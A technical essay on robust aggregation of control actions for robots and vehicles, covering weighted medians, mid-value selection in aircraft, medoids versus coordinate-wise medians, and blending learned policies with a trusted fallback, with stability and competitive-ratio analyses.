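| Above 1/2 | Impossible | 0 | 5 | None needed |

A fallback weight below 1/6, such as 0.1, has no effect, because the output is always the ordinary median of the five copies, wherever the fallback's action lies. An engineer who wants the fallback to affect the output can choose a weight between 1/6 and 3/8 or one between 3/8 and 1/2. Any weight in the second range gives the same result as 0.4.

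### Caution and the single dissenter

At a weight of 0.4, the rule picks the learned proposal closest to the fallback if all five lie on the same side of it, and otherwise picks the fallback's action. This biases the output towards caution even when nothing is wrong. If the five proposals are normally distributed around the right speed with standard deviation σ, the smallest is on average 1.16σ too low. At a weight of 0.3, the rule uses the second smallest, which is on average about 0.5σ too low. With a σ of 0.1 metres per second, the cart would go about 0.12 metres per second too slowly at a weight of 0.4 and about 0.05 at a weight of 0.3.

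The other drawback is that a single copy can stop or slow the cart. If one copy proposes to reverse at 0.1 metres per second while the other four propose to drive forward, the running total is 0.12 after that copy and 0.52 after the fallback, so the cart stops. A proposal of −100 has the same effect. One such copy cannot make the cart reverse, so the clean-range guarantee still holds. If one copy instead proposes to drive forward at 0.2, slower than the other four, the cart drives at 0.2.

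One faulty copy can therefore keep the cart at a standstill indefinitely. Brief errors can also cause frequent stops. If each copy wrongly proposes to reverse in 2 percent of decisions, independently of the others, at least one of the five does so in 9.6 percent of decisions. A cart that makes 50 decisions a second would then receive a command to stop about five times a second. If the fallback's weight is lowered to 0.3, at least two copies must make this error in the same decision to stop the cart, which happens in about 0.4 percent of decisions, or once every five seconds.

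The lower weight gives up some protection against copies that propose far too high a speed. If each copy also does this in 2 percent of decisions, independently of the others, four of the five do it together about once in 1.3 million decisions, or once in seven hours, and all five about once in 72 days. Those intervals would make the lower weight attractive for many machines, but copies of one policy share causes of error, so the real intervals would be much shorter.

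Adding copies reduces the influence of each copy that disagrees, without changing w. With 100 copies and a fallback weight of 0.4, the cart moves only if at least 84 copies are on one side, so 17 that disagree are enough to stop it. But the large policies that control robots are slow to run, so the copies may have to be overlapping plans that the policy has already computed.

### Choosing the weights

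Engineers could also give the more accurate copies more weight, but this can undo the median's protection. The standard weights for a weighted mean of independent estimates are the inverses of their variances. If one of five copies has a typical error a third of the others', it receives nine times the weight of each other copy, or 9/13 of the learned weight. Without a fallback, the median would then always be that copy's proposal, and corrupting that copy alone would break a rule that withstands two corrupted copies under equal weights. *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data* (2014) concludes that, for related estimators, weights that are optimal for accuracy can drastically reduce the breakdown point. Equal weights for the copies are a sensible default unless there is good evidence that one of them fails less often, not just that it is more precise in normal operation.

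The fallback's weight depends on how much the designer trusts it. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, study this choice for the problem of where to build a facility that serves a group of people. The designer has a prediction of the best location and adds copies of that point to the locations that people report. The prediction corresponds to the cart's fallback, even though it may come from a machine-learning model.

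For n people on a straight road, the mechanism adds n − 1 copies of the predicted point to their locations and takes the median. The facility goes to the predicted point unless everybody lives on the same side of it, in which case it goes to the nearest person. With five people, the prediction has a weight of 4/9, so this is the same rule that the cart follows at 0.4. If the aim is to minimise the longest journey, a correct prediction gives the best possible result, and a wrong one makes that journey at most twice as long as necessary. This is because the facility always lies between the two outermost people, so nobody travels further than the distance between them, and even the best location leaves somebody travelling half that distance.

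The trade-off is steeper when the aim is a short average journey and the locations lie on a plane. With no copies of the prediction, the average journey is at most 1.41 times the best possible. With two copies for every three people, again a weight of 0.4, this bound falls to 1.02 when the prediction is right but rises to 5.1 when it is arbitrarily wrong. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no rule in a broad class offers a better trade-off. A high weight therefore suits only a fallback whose action is sensible in nearly every situation.

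A weighting scheme also needs a rule for ties, where the running total of the weights hits exactly one half and every value between two neighbouring proposals is a median. Taking the value where the total first reaches half favours smaller numbers. Suppose the cart's fallback is to stand still, at 0, with a weight of exactly 0.5. The cart stands still if all five copies propose to drive forward, because the total reaches half at 0, but it reverses if all five propose to reverse, because the total then reaches half at one of their proposals.

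Averaging the two middle values treats both directions alike, but a corrupted value can move the average out of the clean range. In Jiang's measurements, this happened in 71 to 84 percent of time steps when exactly half of the plans were corrupted. Choosing the tied value closest to the fallback's action is safer. If the fallback is sound, its action lies in the clean range, so moving towards it cannot take the output out of that range. The clean-range guarantee then also holds when corrupted proposals have exactly half the weight.

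The simplest solution is to use whole-number weights with an odd total, which makes ties impossible. The cart's weights are in the ratio of 10 to 3, so the fallback can have 10 votes and each copy 3, for a total of 25. No group of proposals can then have exactly half the votes, since half is 12.5. Whole numbers also avoid rounding errors, which can leave a running total of decimals slightly below one half when it should be exactly one half.

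### Limiting an action is also a median

A common safety measure is to keep the learned action a within a distance δ of the fallback's action r. The system executes r + δ if a is too high, r − δ if a is too low, and a otherwise. This is the median of r − δ, a and r + δ. With the cart's fallback at 0 and a limit of 0.5, a proposal of 0.3 passes unchanged and a proposal of 9.0 becomes 0.5.

The two fixed values here hold two thirds of the weight, but the learned policy can still determine the median. If the fallback put all of that weight at a single point, the median would always be that point. Splitting the weight between two points leaves an interval in which the median is the learned policy's output.

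The fixed values have a counterpart in voting theory. Suppose the workers in an office vote on the temperature, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own favourite. If the thermostat uses the mean, somebody who wants 19 degrees when the mean is 21 can vote for 10 and pull the result down. If it uses the median, somebody whose favourite is below the result can't lower it by voting lower, and voting above the result could only move it further from their favourite. Rules under which nobody gains by misreporting are called strategy-proof.

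In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified every such rule that treats all voters alike. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) restates his theorem that each of these rules takes the median of the n real votes and n + 1 fixed values, which Moulin called phantom voters. With one voter there are two phantoms, so the rule must clamp the vote to the interval between them, which may be unbounded or a single point.

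The theorem is useful for learned policies, even though a policy doesn't have a favourite outcome the way an office worker does, because a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration also gives no extra influence to an outlier. Jennings and colleagues prove that under any strategy-proof rule, moving one vote moves the result by at most the same amount. For small changes, though, the mean is steadier. If the cart's lowest proposal changes from 1.0 to 0.9, the median changes by the full 0.1 and the mean by only 0.012.

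Phantoms can also combine both kinds of protection in one rule. Moulin's theorem allows six phantoms for five copies. One such rule puts four of them at 0, one at −2 and one at 2, and takes the middle of the eleven values. The cart still drives at 1.0 metres per second with the original proposals, even if a fault changes the other four proposals to 100. If all five become 100, the result is 2.

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) compares the two guarantees in a system where several programs recommend how to respond to a suspicious user. Taking the middle recommendation keeps the response within the range of the honest ones. Limiting each recommendation to a range around a trusted estimate and then averaging keeps the result near that estimate even if all the recommendations are hostile, but the average can fall outside the honest range. The paper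 also considers taking the most severe recommendation, which ensures that the response is never weaker than the strictest honest program recommends, but lets a single false alarm trigger a severe response.

### Mid-value selection and trimming

Decades ago, aircraft engineers were already using medians to combine redundant control signals, a method they called mid-value selection. *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) tested the method at NASA for an experimental helicopter control system. Four independent computers each calculated four control signals, and a program had 50 milliseconds to choose one value for each signal.

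The program first excluded as faulty any channel whose average difference from the others exceeded 4 percent of the signal's amplitude for about a second, and readmitted it after two seconds of normal readings. If all four channels seemed sound, the program dropped the one with the oldest data and used the middle value of the other three. After one failure, it used the middle value of the remaining three. After two failures there was no middle value, so it used the more recent of the two signals. If those two drifted apart, the program could not determine by voting which was wrong.

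In simulations with slight noise and no faults, mid-value selection had the smallest error of the five methods that Davis compared. But across all the tests, it detected only 74 percent of faults, while the other methods detected 88 to 94 percent. When a fault replaced a channel's signal with random values, the error of mid-value selection was at least ten times that of any other method, because the program sometimes passed on a faulty signal. This probably happened because the tests kept adding faults, and two undetected faults can supply two of the three values in the vote. Davis suggested combining mid-value selection with a better fault check.

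The same applies to the cart. A median tolerates a limited number of bad proposals at once, and a broken copy counts toward that limit for as long as it stays in the vote. Removing the copy restores the lost tolerance and also prevents the copy from stopping the cart.

Airliners have also used mid-value selection. The patent *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions* describes the Boeing 777's flight controls as having at least three channels, each with three computers that use different processors and compilers. The primary flight computers performed the selection.

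Groups of robots use a related rule when each robot has to agree with its neighbours on a value such as a shared speed. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which every robot sorts the values it receives. The robot discards the F highest values above its own, or all the values above its own if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the lowest values below its own. It then takes a weighted average of the remaining values, including its own. This keeps some of the smoothing of a mean while rejecting extremes.

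If at most F robots are faulty, the new value stays within the range of the sound robots' values. Suppose a value higher than every sound one survived the trimming. The robot would then have discarded F values at least as high, all from faulty robots. That would make F + 1 faulty robots, which contradicts the assumption. The rule's original paper only outlined this proof, and Tekriwal and colleagues had a computer check a full version.

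This kind of trimming is also biased towards staying put. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) examines when a few leaders can bring the whole group to a value outside its current range. With only F leaders, a robot may discard all of their values as extremes, even though they are correct. At least F + 1 leaders are therefore necessary, just as all five of the cart's copies must propose driving forward before it will move.

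## Medians of whole actions: geometry and measurements

Most machines need several numbers for each action. A car needs a steering angle and an acceleration, and a robot arm needs a position, an orientation and a grip width. Such lists have no natural order from smallest to largest, so there is more than one way to extend the median to them:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each component separately and puts the results together.
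- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals.
- The medoid is the proposal with the smallest total distance to the other proposals, so the output is always an action that somebody proposed.

All three give the ordinary median for an odd number of equally weighted actions that are single numbers, but they can give very different results when each action has two or more components.

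### Three safe actions and an unsafe median

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle in the middle of a wide road and receives three proposed actions, all of them safe. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and acceleration from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). One copy of the learned policy proposes (−1, 0.5), which passes the obstacle on the left while speeding up. Another proposes (1, 0.5), which passes it on the right. The fallback proposes (0, −1), which brakes in a straight line.

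| Rule | Steering | Acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | Drives straight on at the same speed |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0.5 | Accelerates straight at the obstacle |
| Geometric median | 0 | −0.08 | Drives straight on, barely braking |
| Medoid | 0 | −1 | Brakes fully |

The coordinate-wise median is the worst of the four. It combines the fallback's steering with the acceleration of the two swerves, but driving straight is safe only while braking. The medoid avoids this because it always returns one of the proposals whole. The two swerves are 2 units apart and each is 1.80 from the fallback, so the medoid is the fallback, with a total distance of 3.61 compared with 3.80 for each swerve.

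Giving the fallback more weight doesn't reliably fix the coordinate-wise median. Even when the fallback has a weight of 0.49, the two swerves together outweigh it on acceleration, so the car still accelerates at 0.5. The geometric median becomes the fallback's action once the fallback's weight is just over 0.45, because the swerves partly cancel each other.

But the medoid can also fail. In the earlier example of the tree, two sound copies steer 10 degrees left, two steer 10 degrees right, and a corrupted copy goes straight. The corrupted proposal has a total distance of 40 degrees to the others, while each sound one has 50, so the medoid is the corrupted proposal and the car hits the tree.

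### What corrupted proposals can still do

While corrupted proposals hold less than half the weight, each component of the coordinate-wise median stays within the range of the clean proposals' values for that component, but the components together can still form an action that makes no sense. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with the three vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If each vector is a proposal for how three winches should share a load, its shares add up to 1 and the winches hold up the whole load. The coordinate-wise median is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which holds up only half of it, even though no proposal was corrupted.

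A stronger guarantee would keep the output inside the convex hull of the sound proposals, the set of all their weighted averages. Every point in that set carries the full load. Vaidya and Garg prove that this guarantee requires at least (d + 1)f + 1 proposals when the action has d ≥ 2 components and up to f proposals may be corrupted. They study a network of computers that must agree on a vector, but the geometric reason applies to any aggregation rule. Suppose three proposals form a triangle and an unknown one of them is corrupted. The output must lie on the side that joins the two sound proposals. Since any of the three could be corrupted, the output would have to lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible.

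This guarantee is expensive for robots. An action with seven components needs nine proposals to tolerate one corrupted proposal and 17 to tolerate two.

The geometric median offers a guarantee about distance instead. As with single numbers, each proposal pulls on the output with the same force at any distance. Suppose that a share α of the proposals, more than half, lies within a distance r of some good action, and that the output is a larger distance D from that action. Each sound proposal pulls the output towards the good action with at least √(1 − r²/D²) of its force, and each corrupted one can pull directly away with all of its force. The forces can balance only if α√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ 1 − α, which gives

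D ≤ αr/√(2α − 1).

*Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) proves this bound. With seven proposals, the output is at most 1.09r from the good action if two are corrupted and 1.51r if three are. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) gives a simpler but looser bound, r/(2α − 1), which allows 7r with three corrupted. The coordinate-wise median can be further away. If f of the seven proposals are corrupted, at least 4 − f of the 7 − f sound ones must be at least as far from the good action in each component as the median is. The median's squared distance is therefore at most r²(7 − f)/(4 − f). For actions with seven components, this allows 1.58r with two corrupted proposals and 2r with three.

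The rules also differ in how much they depend on the choice of axes. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) notes that the coordinate-wise median takes both of its medians in one fixed coordinate system. If the three points from the car example are target positions for a gripper on a table, in units of 10 centimetres, their median is (0, 0.5). If an engineer turns the axes by 45 degrees and recalculates, the median moves 10 centimetres, to the point that was (0, −0.5) in the original axes. This matters more for a gripper, whose axes often point in arbitrary directions, than for a car, where steering and acceleration are naturally separate.

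Rotating the axes doesn't change the geometric median or the medoid, but changing the units can. Both depend on a distance between whole actions, so someone must decide how much steering is equivalent to a given amount of braking. In the car example, if steering differences are scaled to less than about 87 percent of their original size, the two swerves tie as the medoid and the fallback isn't selected.

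### When to check the result

The coordinate-wise or geometric median of several proposed actions can be a new action, which a monitor that checked only the proposals has not approved. Whether it needs its own check depends on the shape of the set of safe actions. If the only limits are on individual components, such as a maximum steering angle and a maximum speed, the coordinate-wise median of safe proposals is always safe. The geometric median of safe proposals is safe whenever every weighted average of safe actions is also safe. Neither condition holds when there is an obstacle in the way, because passing on the left and passing on the right are both safe but the action halfway between them is not.

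A medoid needs no second check if the monitor has already removed every unsafe proposal. Without that first check, any of the three rules can return an unsafe action. Putting the monitor after the aggregation rule is usually simpler. There it checks one action instead of seven and switches to the fallback if that action fails. The monitor then provides the safety guarantee, as in Simplex, and the median is used to make interventions rarer.

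### Overlapping plans as a source of proposals

In a September 2026 study, Jiang tested how much the coordinate-wise median helps when a robot already has several plans for the same moment. In the main setup, each plan contains 15 usable actions and the policy makes a new plan every two time steps. Time step 100 therefore has eight proposals, from the plans made at steps 86, 88 and so on through 100. Step 101 has only seven, because the plan from step 86 ends at step 100. Taking the median requires no retraining or extra runs of the policy, and it takes less than 0.3 percent of the computing time for a decision.

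The experiments used four simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot arm lifts a cube, moves a can into a bin or places a square nut on a peg. In the fourth, PushT, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Jiang attacked the images used for several consecutive plans and left the others clean. For each attacked image, a program searched for small pixel changes that would increase the policy's error. Jiang ran the weighted mean and the median from the same random seeds so that he could compare them episode by episode.

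| Task | Images attacked in every seven | Success with mean (%) | Success with median (%) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 2 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Can | 3 | 33.5 | 67.5 | 200 |
| Can | 4 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| Nut | 3 | 67 | 84 | 100 |
| Nut | 4 | 41 | 60 | 200 |
| Nut | 5 | 38 | 38 | 50 |
| Cube | 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The can task with three attacked images showed the largest improvement. Only the median succeeded in 78 of its 200 episodes, and only the mean succeeded in 10. Across all 25 combinations of setup and attack level, the median never scored lower than the mean, and it was significantly better in 15 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most combinations had only 50 episodes, and repeating one of them with the same seeds changed the result by 8 percentage points, so the smaller gains may be noise. However, noise would not easily produce such a consistent pattern across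 25 combinations.

The clean-range guarantee held in every time step where it applied. It requires a majority of clean plans, but when three of every seven images are bad, eight consecutive plans can include four bad ones. Even without the guarantee, the median raised success from 12 to 36 percent in a setup where the policy planned at every step and at least half the plans were always corrupted. The median left the clean range there, but usually by less than the mean did.

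The median still helped when the attack was stronger. With two of seven images attacked, Jiang gave the program 50, 200 and 500 search steps per image, and the median recovered 82, 75 and 78 percent of the success lost to the attack. The benefit also extended to ACT, a different kind of policy, but only under a weaker attack. At 20 search steps, the median raised ACT's success on the can task from 1 to 59.5 percent, but at 200 steps both rules scored zero.

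Blank frames are a more ordinary fault, and the median helped less with them. With two blank images in seven, it raised success from 51 to 69 percent. With three, success rose from 12 to 18.5 percent, and with four it stayed at zero. Other faults, such as motion blur, a single outdated frame or a partly covered camera, lowered success by at most 8 points even without the median. This suggests that the choice of rule matters less for everyday camera faults than the attack results imply.

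### Medoids and the freedom inside the clean range

The failure in the steering example seems to be rare in these tasks. In 82,432 time steps of the can task with corrupted plans, the coordinate-wise median matched an actual proposal only 0.03 percent of the time, but it was usually close to one, with a gap of 13 percent of the average distance between two proposals. This is probably because successive plans from one policy tend to go around an obstacle on the same side. A policy whose plans switch sides partway through would be a harder test.

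Jiang also compared six rules on the can task with two of the seven images attacked. Over 50 episodes, using only the newest plan gave 48 percent success, and both the weighted and the unweighted mean gave 60. The coordinate-wise median reached 88 percent, a medoid 94, and a medoid computed after dropping the most extreme proposals 96. In a larger comparison with 200 episodes, the medoids were 3.5 to 5 points ahead of the median, but the difference was not statistically significant. I would still try a medoid first for a robot that moves among obstacles, because a medoid is always one of the proposed actions.

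To measure how much damage corrupted proposals could do inside the clean range, Jiang replaced them with whatever values moved the median furthest. With three of seven proposals corrupted, success was 95.5 percent on the can task and 83.5 percent on the nut task. It fell to 88 and 65 percent when the values pushed the median in the same direction at every step, because small errors then add up instead of partly canceling. A guarantee about each action therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole movement will succeed.

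Without corruption, the median's success rate was the same as the mean's in five of eight setups, 4 points lower in one, and slightly higher in the two PushT setups. None of these differences was significant.

All of this evidence comes from one author's simulated experiments on only two families of policy, and nobody appears to have repeated them independently. The method needs overlapping plans, so it can't be used with a policy that outputs one action at a time, as OpenVLA does. Other policies make long plans but discard the actions that would overlap with the next plan. According to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot policy π0 predicts 50 actions and executes 16 or 25 of them before planning again. Keeping the rest would give three or four proposals per time step if it executes 16, but only two if it executes 25, and one bad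 plan would then be half of the total. Jiang notes that π0's developers also tried averaging overlapping plans and found that it hurt performance.

### Choosing one plan instead of merging them

Several other methods pick a single proposal, as a medoid does, but choose it by a different criterion. In *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose among six to eight overlapping plans. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for completing the task, while the original policy stays unchanged.

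On PushT, one standard policy succeeded 72.6 percent of the time when it executed eight actions of each plan before planning again. Averaging the overlapping plans gave 74.1 percent, and the trained selector gave 96 percent. On a furniture-assembly task with sensor noise, the selector raised the same kind of policy's success rate from 14.1 to 63.4 percent. It tended to choose recent plans during precise steps, such as inserting a part, and older plans while moving parts. These gains are larger than any measured for a median on clean data, but they require a simulator and a training run for each task. On a real robot, the selector alone could not complete the assembly reliably and needed a second learned correction.

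Neither Weng and colleagues nor Jiang compared the selector with the median, and no one has proved a breakdown point for the selector. It may learn to reject the kinds of bad plan that occur in training, but nothing stops it from choosing a bad plan of an unfamiliar kind.

A policy that generates its plans partly at random can also produce many proposals from one image. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) samples 100 plans at a time and executes the one whose last action lies where the plans' last actions are most concentrated. This handles the tree example better than a medoid does. If only close neighbours count, each sound copy has one and the corrupted copy has none, so the car goes left or right.

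Choosing the densest point gives a weaker guarantee than taking the median or medoid, because a corrupted minority can determine the result if its plans agree more closely than those of the sound majority. Suppose four sound plans put a gripper at 20, 25, 30 and 35 centimetres, and three corrupted plans all put it at 100. The median and medoid are both 35, but the densest point is 100.

Rosasco and colleagues report that average success in simulation rose modestly, from 84.9 to 88.2 percent with one network design and from 79.3 to 81.2 percent with another. Choosing the least typical plan instead lowered the first design's average to 71.6 percent, which is better evidence that outliers do harm. On a real arm, the method picked up a soft toy in 48 of 50 attempts instead of 45 and sorted cubes in 44 of 100 instead of 41. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The extra sampling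 and selection added 16 milliseconds to a 77-millisecond decision.

A blank frame affects all 100 samples, because they come from the same image, but it spoils only one of several overlapping plans. In a related result from their own setting, Weng and colleagues found that choosing among plans from different moments worked better than choosing among samples from one moment.

Any rule that picks a single plan can also switch between plans too often. If it chooses the left swerve at one step and the right swerve at the next, the car goes roughly straight. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) therefore favours samples that continue the previous plan. Weng and colleagues penalised departures from the last chosen plan. A small penalty raised success on one assembly task from 68.1 to 74.4 percent, but a penalty five times as large lowered it to 67.5 percent, probably because it also discouraged necessary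 corrections.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that more samples help only if the system can recognize a good one. To test how hard this is, the researchers in *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) sampled 16 plans at each of 64 moments from four tasks and followed all 1,024 to the end. Choosing with hindsight would have given 59.4 percent success, compared with 50.2 percent for choosing at random. The best automatic selector reached 51.6 percent, which was not clearly better than random.

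*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) merges proposals with a rule that can change from a median into a mean. The rule is meant for training, when a human expert and ten versions of a learned policy control a robot together. For each component of the action, it finds the value that minimizes the sum of the distances to the proposals, with each distance raised to a power p. At p = 1 the result is the median, at p = 2 it is the mean, and as p grows further it approaches the midpoint between the two extremes. The value of p depends on the spread of the proposals and is low when a few lie far from the rest.

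This rejects a lone outlier but not a large minority. Suppose all eleven proposals have equal weight and each is at either 0 or 1. If one is at 1, the output stays almost exactly at 0. If four are at 1, the spread looks even, p rises to about 9, and the output moves to 0.48, whereas a median would still be 0.

Kobayashi mainly wanted smooth control rather than protection from corrupted proposals. He tested the rule on a four-legged robot that scoops up balls with a net. When control switched between the human and the policy, sudden changes of command led to collisions with walls. After 30 minutes of training with merged actions and smoother random variation, the robot scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. The policies from two comparison methods never scooped up all three, though Kobayashi trained each only once.

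## Blending a learned action with a trusted reference

When there is only one learned policy and one fallback, a median has two proposals and no majority to rely on. Blending works with just these two. It takes the learned action a and a trusted reference action r, here the fallback's, and the system executes

u = λa + (1 − λ)r.

The trust parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the fallback is in full control, and at 1 the learned policy is.

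A fixed mix shrinks an outlier but does not reject it. With a reference action r = 0 and a weight λ = 0.3 on the learned action, a proposal of 100 becomes 30, and a proposal of 1,000 becomes 300. The mix shrinks sensible proposals by the same factor, so if the policy correctly proposes that a cart drive at 1.0 metres per second, the cart drives at 0.3. Reducing the proposal of 100 to 0.5 would require λ = 0.005, which leaves the learned policy almost no influence.

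Projection limits the distance from the reference instead. If a is within a distance R of r, the system executes a unchanged; otherwise it executes the nearest point within that distance, r + R(a − r)/‖a − r‖. When the action is a single number, this limits a to the range from r − R to r + R, which is the same as taking the median of r − R, a and r + R. When the action has several components, projection shortens the deviation a − r but keeps its direction. With r = (0, 0) and R = 1, a proposal of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while limiting each component to 1 separately would give (1, 1).

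The output stays within R of the reference however extreme the learned action is, but small deviations can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot should hold its position, and the learned policy pushes it the permitted 5 centimetres to the right at every step. If the fallback corrects half of the remaining error each time, the robot settles 10 centimetres from its target. If the fallback only switches off the motors, the robot drifts another 5 centimetres at every step, without limit. Projection therefore needs a fallback that corrects earlier deviations.

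### Two stable controllers, one unstable mix

A mix can also fail when both of its ingredients are good. In a simple model of control, the state is a list of numbers that are all zero at the target, and each controller multiplies this list by a matrix at every step. Take two controllers with these matrices, written row by row:

M₁ = [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [4, 0]].

From the state (1, 1), the first controller takes the system to (4, 0) and then to (0, 0), while the second takes it to (0, 4) and then to (0, 0). Each reaches the target in two steps from any starting point. Their average is [[0, 2], [2, 0]], which has eigenvalues 2 and −2. With this average, the state goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2) to (4, 4), and after ten steps both coordinates are 1,024.

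The two numbers form a loop in which each affects the other, and each controller removes a different link. Averaging the controllers weakens both links but removes neither, so an error becomes four times as large each time it goes around the loop. If the second controller has weight λ, the eigenvalues are ±4√(λ(1 − λ)), and the mix is unstable for every λ between about 0.07 and 0.93.

Switching between the controllers at every step is even worse, because the state goes from (1, 1) to (4, 0), (0, 16) and (64, 0). A dwell time of two steps would solve this, since either controller needs only two steps to finish.

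Making λ very small does not always make the mix stable. At 0.05 the mix above is stable, but if the 4 in the second matrix becomes a 6, the mix is unstable again, even though the second controller alone still reaches the target in two steps. In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that for any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, and almost any linear controller, there is a second controller that is stable alone but makes the mix unstable. The theorem applies to systems with at least two state variables and full control over all of them. The problem cannot occur with one state variable, because a weighted average of two factors smaller than 1 in size is also smaller than 1 in size.

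Projection limits the damage in this example. Suppose the first controller is the fallback and an action of size R moves the state by R. The fallback removes any error within two steps, so only the last two deviations matter. The state therefore stays within 4R + R = 5R of the target, but it may never settle at the target.

### Lowering λ during operation

Li and colleagues restore stability by starting λ at 1 and only letting it decrease. At each step where the system is not exactly at its target, λ drops by a fixed amount α, or to a running estimate of the advice's quality if that is lower. With α = 0.1, the fallback has full control after at most ten such steps, so the system cannot stay in an unstable mix.

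The proof assumes a fallback designed from a linear model that is roughly right. The real system may differ from the model by an unknown remainder, which must be zero at the target and may change by at most C_ℓ for each unit of change in the state and action. The requirement is

C_ℓ < (1 − ρ)/(C_F(1 + ‖K‖)),

where ‖K‖ measures how strongly the fallback reacts, and at most C_F·ρᵗ of an error remains after t steps in the linear model. If the fallback removes 10 percent of an error per step, so that ρ = 0.9, and C_F and ‖K‖ are both 1, C_ℓ must be below 0.05.

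Under these conditions the state shrinks exponentially in the long run, but it can grow a great deal first. In the example with the two matrices, suppose the second controller is the learned policy and λ falls from 1 in steps of 0.1. Starting from (1, 1), the state grows to about 380 before λ reaches 0 and the fallback brings it back to zero. With steps of 0.5, the peak is only 8. This growth is consistent with the theorem, because its bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the handover. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a robot will avoid hitting a wall before its state returns to zero.

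In simulation, Li and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart, using a fallback whose model used masses twice their true values. The adaptive mix kept the pole up from large starting angles at which two of the four learned policies failed. In these tests, they also limited how quickly λ could fall so that the fallback would not take over too soon.

A second test used records from a car park with electric-vehicle chargers. The learned policy was trained on data from May to August 2019, before the pandemic changed people's arrival times.

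| Test period | Average reward, learned policy alone | Average reward, adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,601.9 | 1,489.3 |
| February to May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540.3 | 1,951.2 |

Blending lowered performance by 7 percent while the training data still matched conditions, and raised it by 27 percent in 2021. The comparison has no results for the fallback alone, so it is unclear whether the fallback would have done as well by itself.

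### Consistency and robustness

Consistency and robustness describe the trade-off in a blend. Both are values of the competitive ratio, the controller's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the ratio when the learned advice is perfect, and robustness is the largest ratio that any advice can cause. A controller that always follows its advice can have a consistency of 1, the best possible value, but no limit on its cost when the advice is wrong.

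In *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints*, Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues (2024) measure consistency against the cost of the advice rather than the optimum. If the advice would cost 120 and the optimum is 100, a consistency of 1.1 allows a cost of 132. Under the first definition, a consistency of 1.1 would guarantee nothing here, because the advice is imperfect. They study how to shift flexible work, such as computing jobs, to hours with cleaner electricity, and their algorithm achieves the best possible robustness for any chosen consistency.

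Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, derive a bound for a standard control problem. The state follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, and the cost adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. A learned model predicts the disturbances w, such as gusts of wind. The controller applies its usual feedback, −Kx, plus λ times a correction for the predicted disturbances. Changing λ never changes the feedback, so the instability from the matrix example cannot arise. For a fixed λ, the competitive ratio is at most

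1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }.

Here ε is the total squared prediction error, weighted by its effect on the control, OPT is the lowest possible cost, W measures the size of the predictions, and ‖H‖ and C depend on the system. In the first expression, λ²ε/OPT is the penalty for following wrong predictions and (1 − λ)²/C is the penalty for ignoring right ones. The second expression limits the loss for any error, but it grows with the size of the predictions, so one absurdly large prediction can make it arbitrarily large.

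To see the trade-off, we choose units in which 2‖H‖/C = 1 and write e for Cε/OPT. The first expression then gives a bound of 1 + λ²e + (1 − λ)².

| Prediction error e | Bound at λ = 1 | Bound at λ = 0.5 | Bound at λ = 0 | Best λ | Bound at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The best λ is 1/(1 + e), and with it the bound never exceeds 2. But nobody knows e in advance.

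A controller can have good consistency and robustness and still not be useful. Li and colleagues show this with a rule that follows the predictions fully until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then permanently stops using them. The rule has perfect consistency and, over a long run, the best possible robustness, yet one slightly wrong prediction is enough to make it discard all later ones. Neither measure reflects this flaw because they cover only perfect advice and the worst case.

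### Learning how much to trust

The 2021 paper's self-tuning controller chooses the λ that would have worked best so far. In a simplified form with a single number per step, prediction ŵ and actual disturbance w, this is

λ = Σwŵ / Σŵ²,

summed over the whole past. If the disturbances have always been half as large as predicted, λ is 0.5. The competitive ratio is then at most the bound at the best λ plus a term for how much the disturbances and predictions vary over the run. In simulations of a robot following a path and of charging stations with batteries, the controller did nearly as well as the best fixed λ at each level of error.

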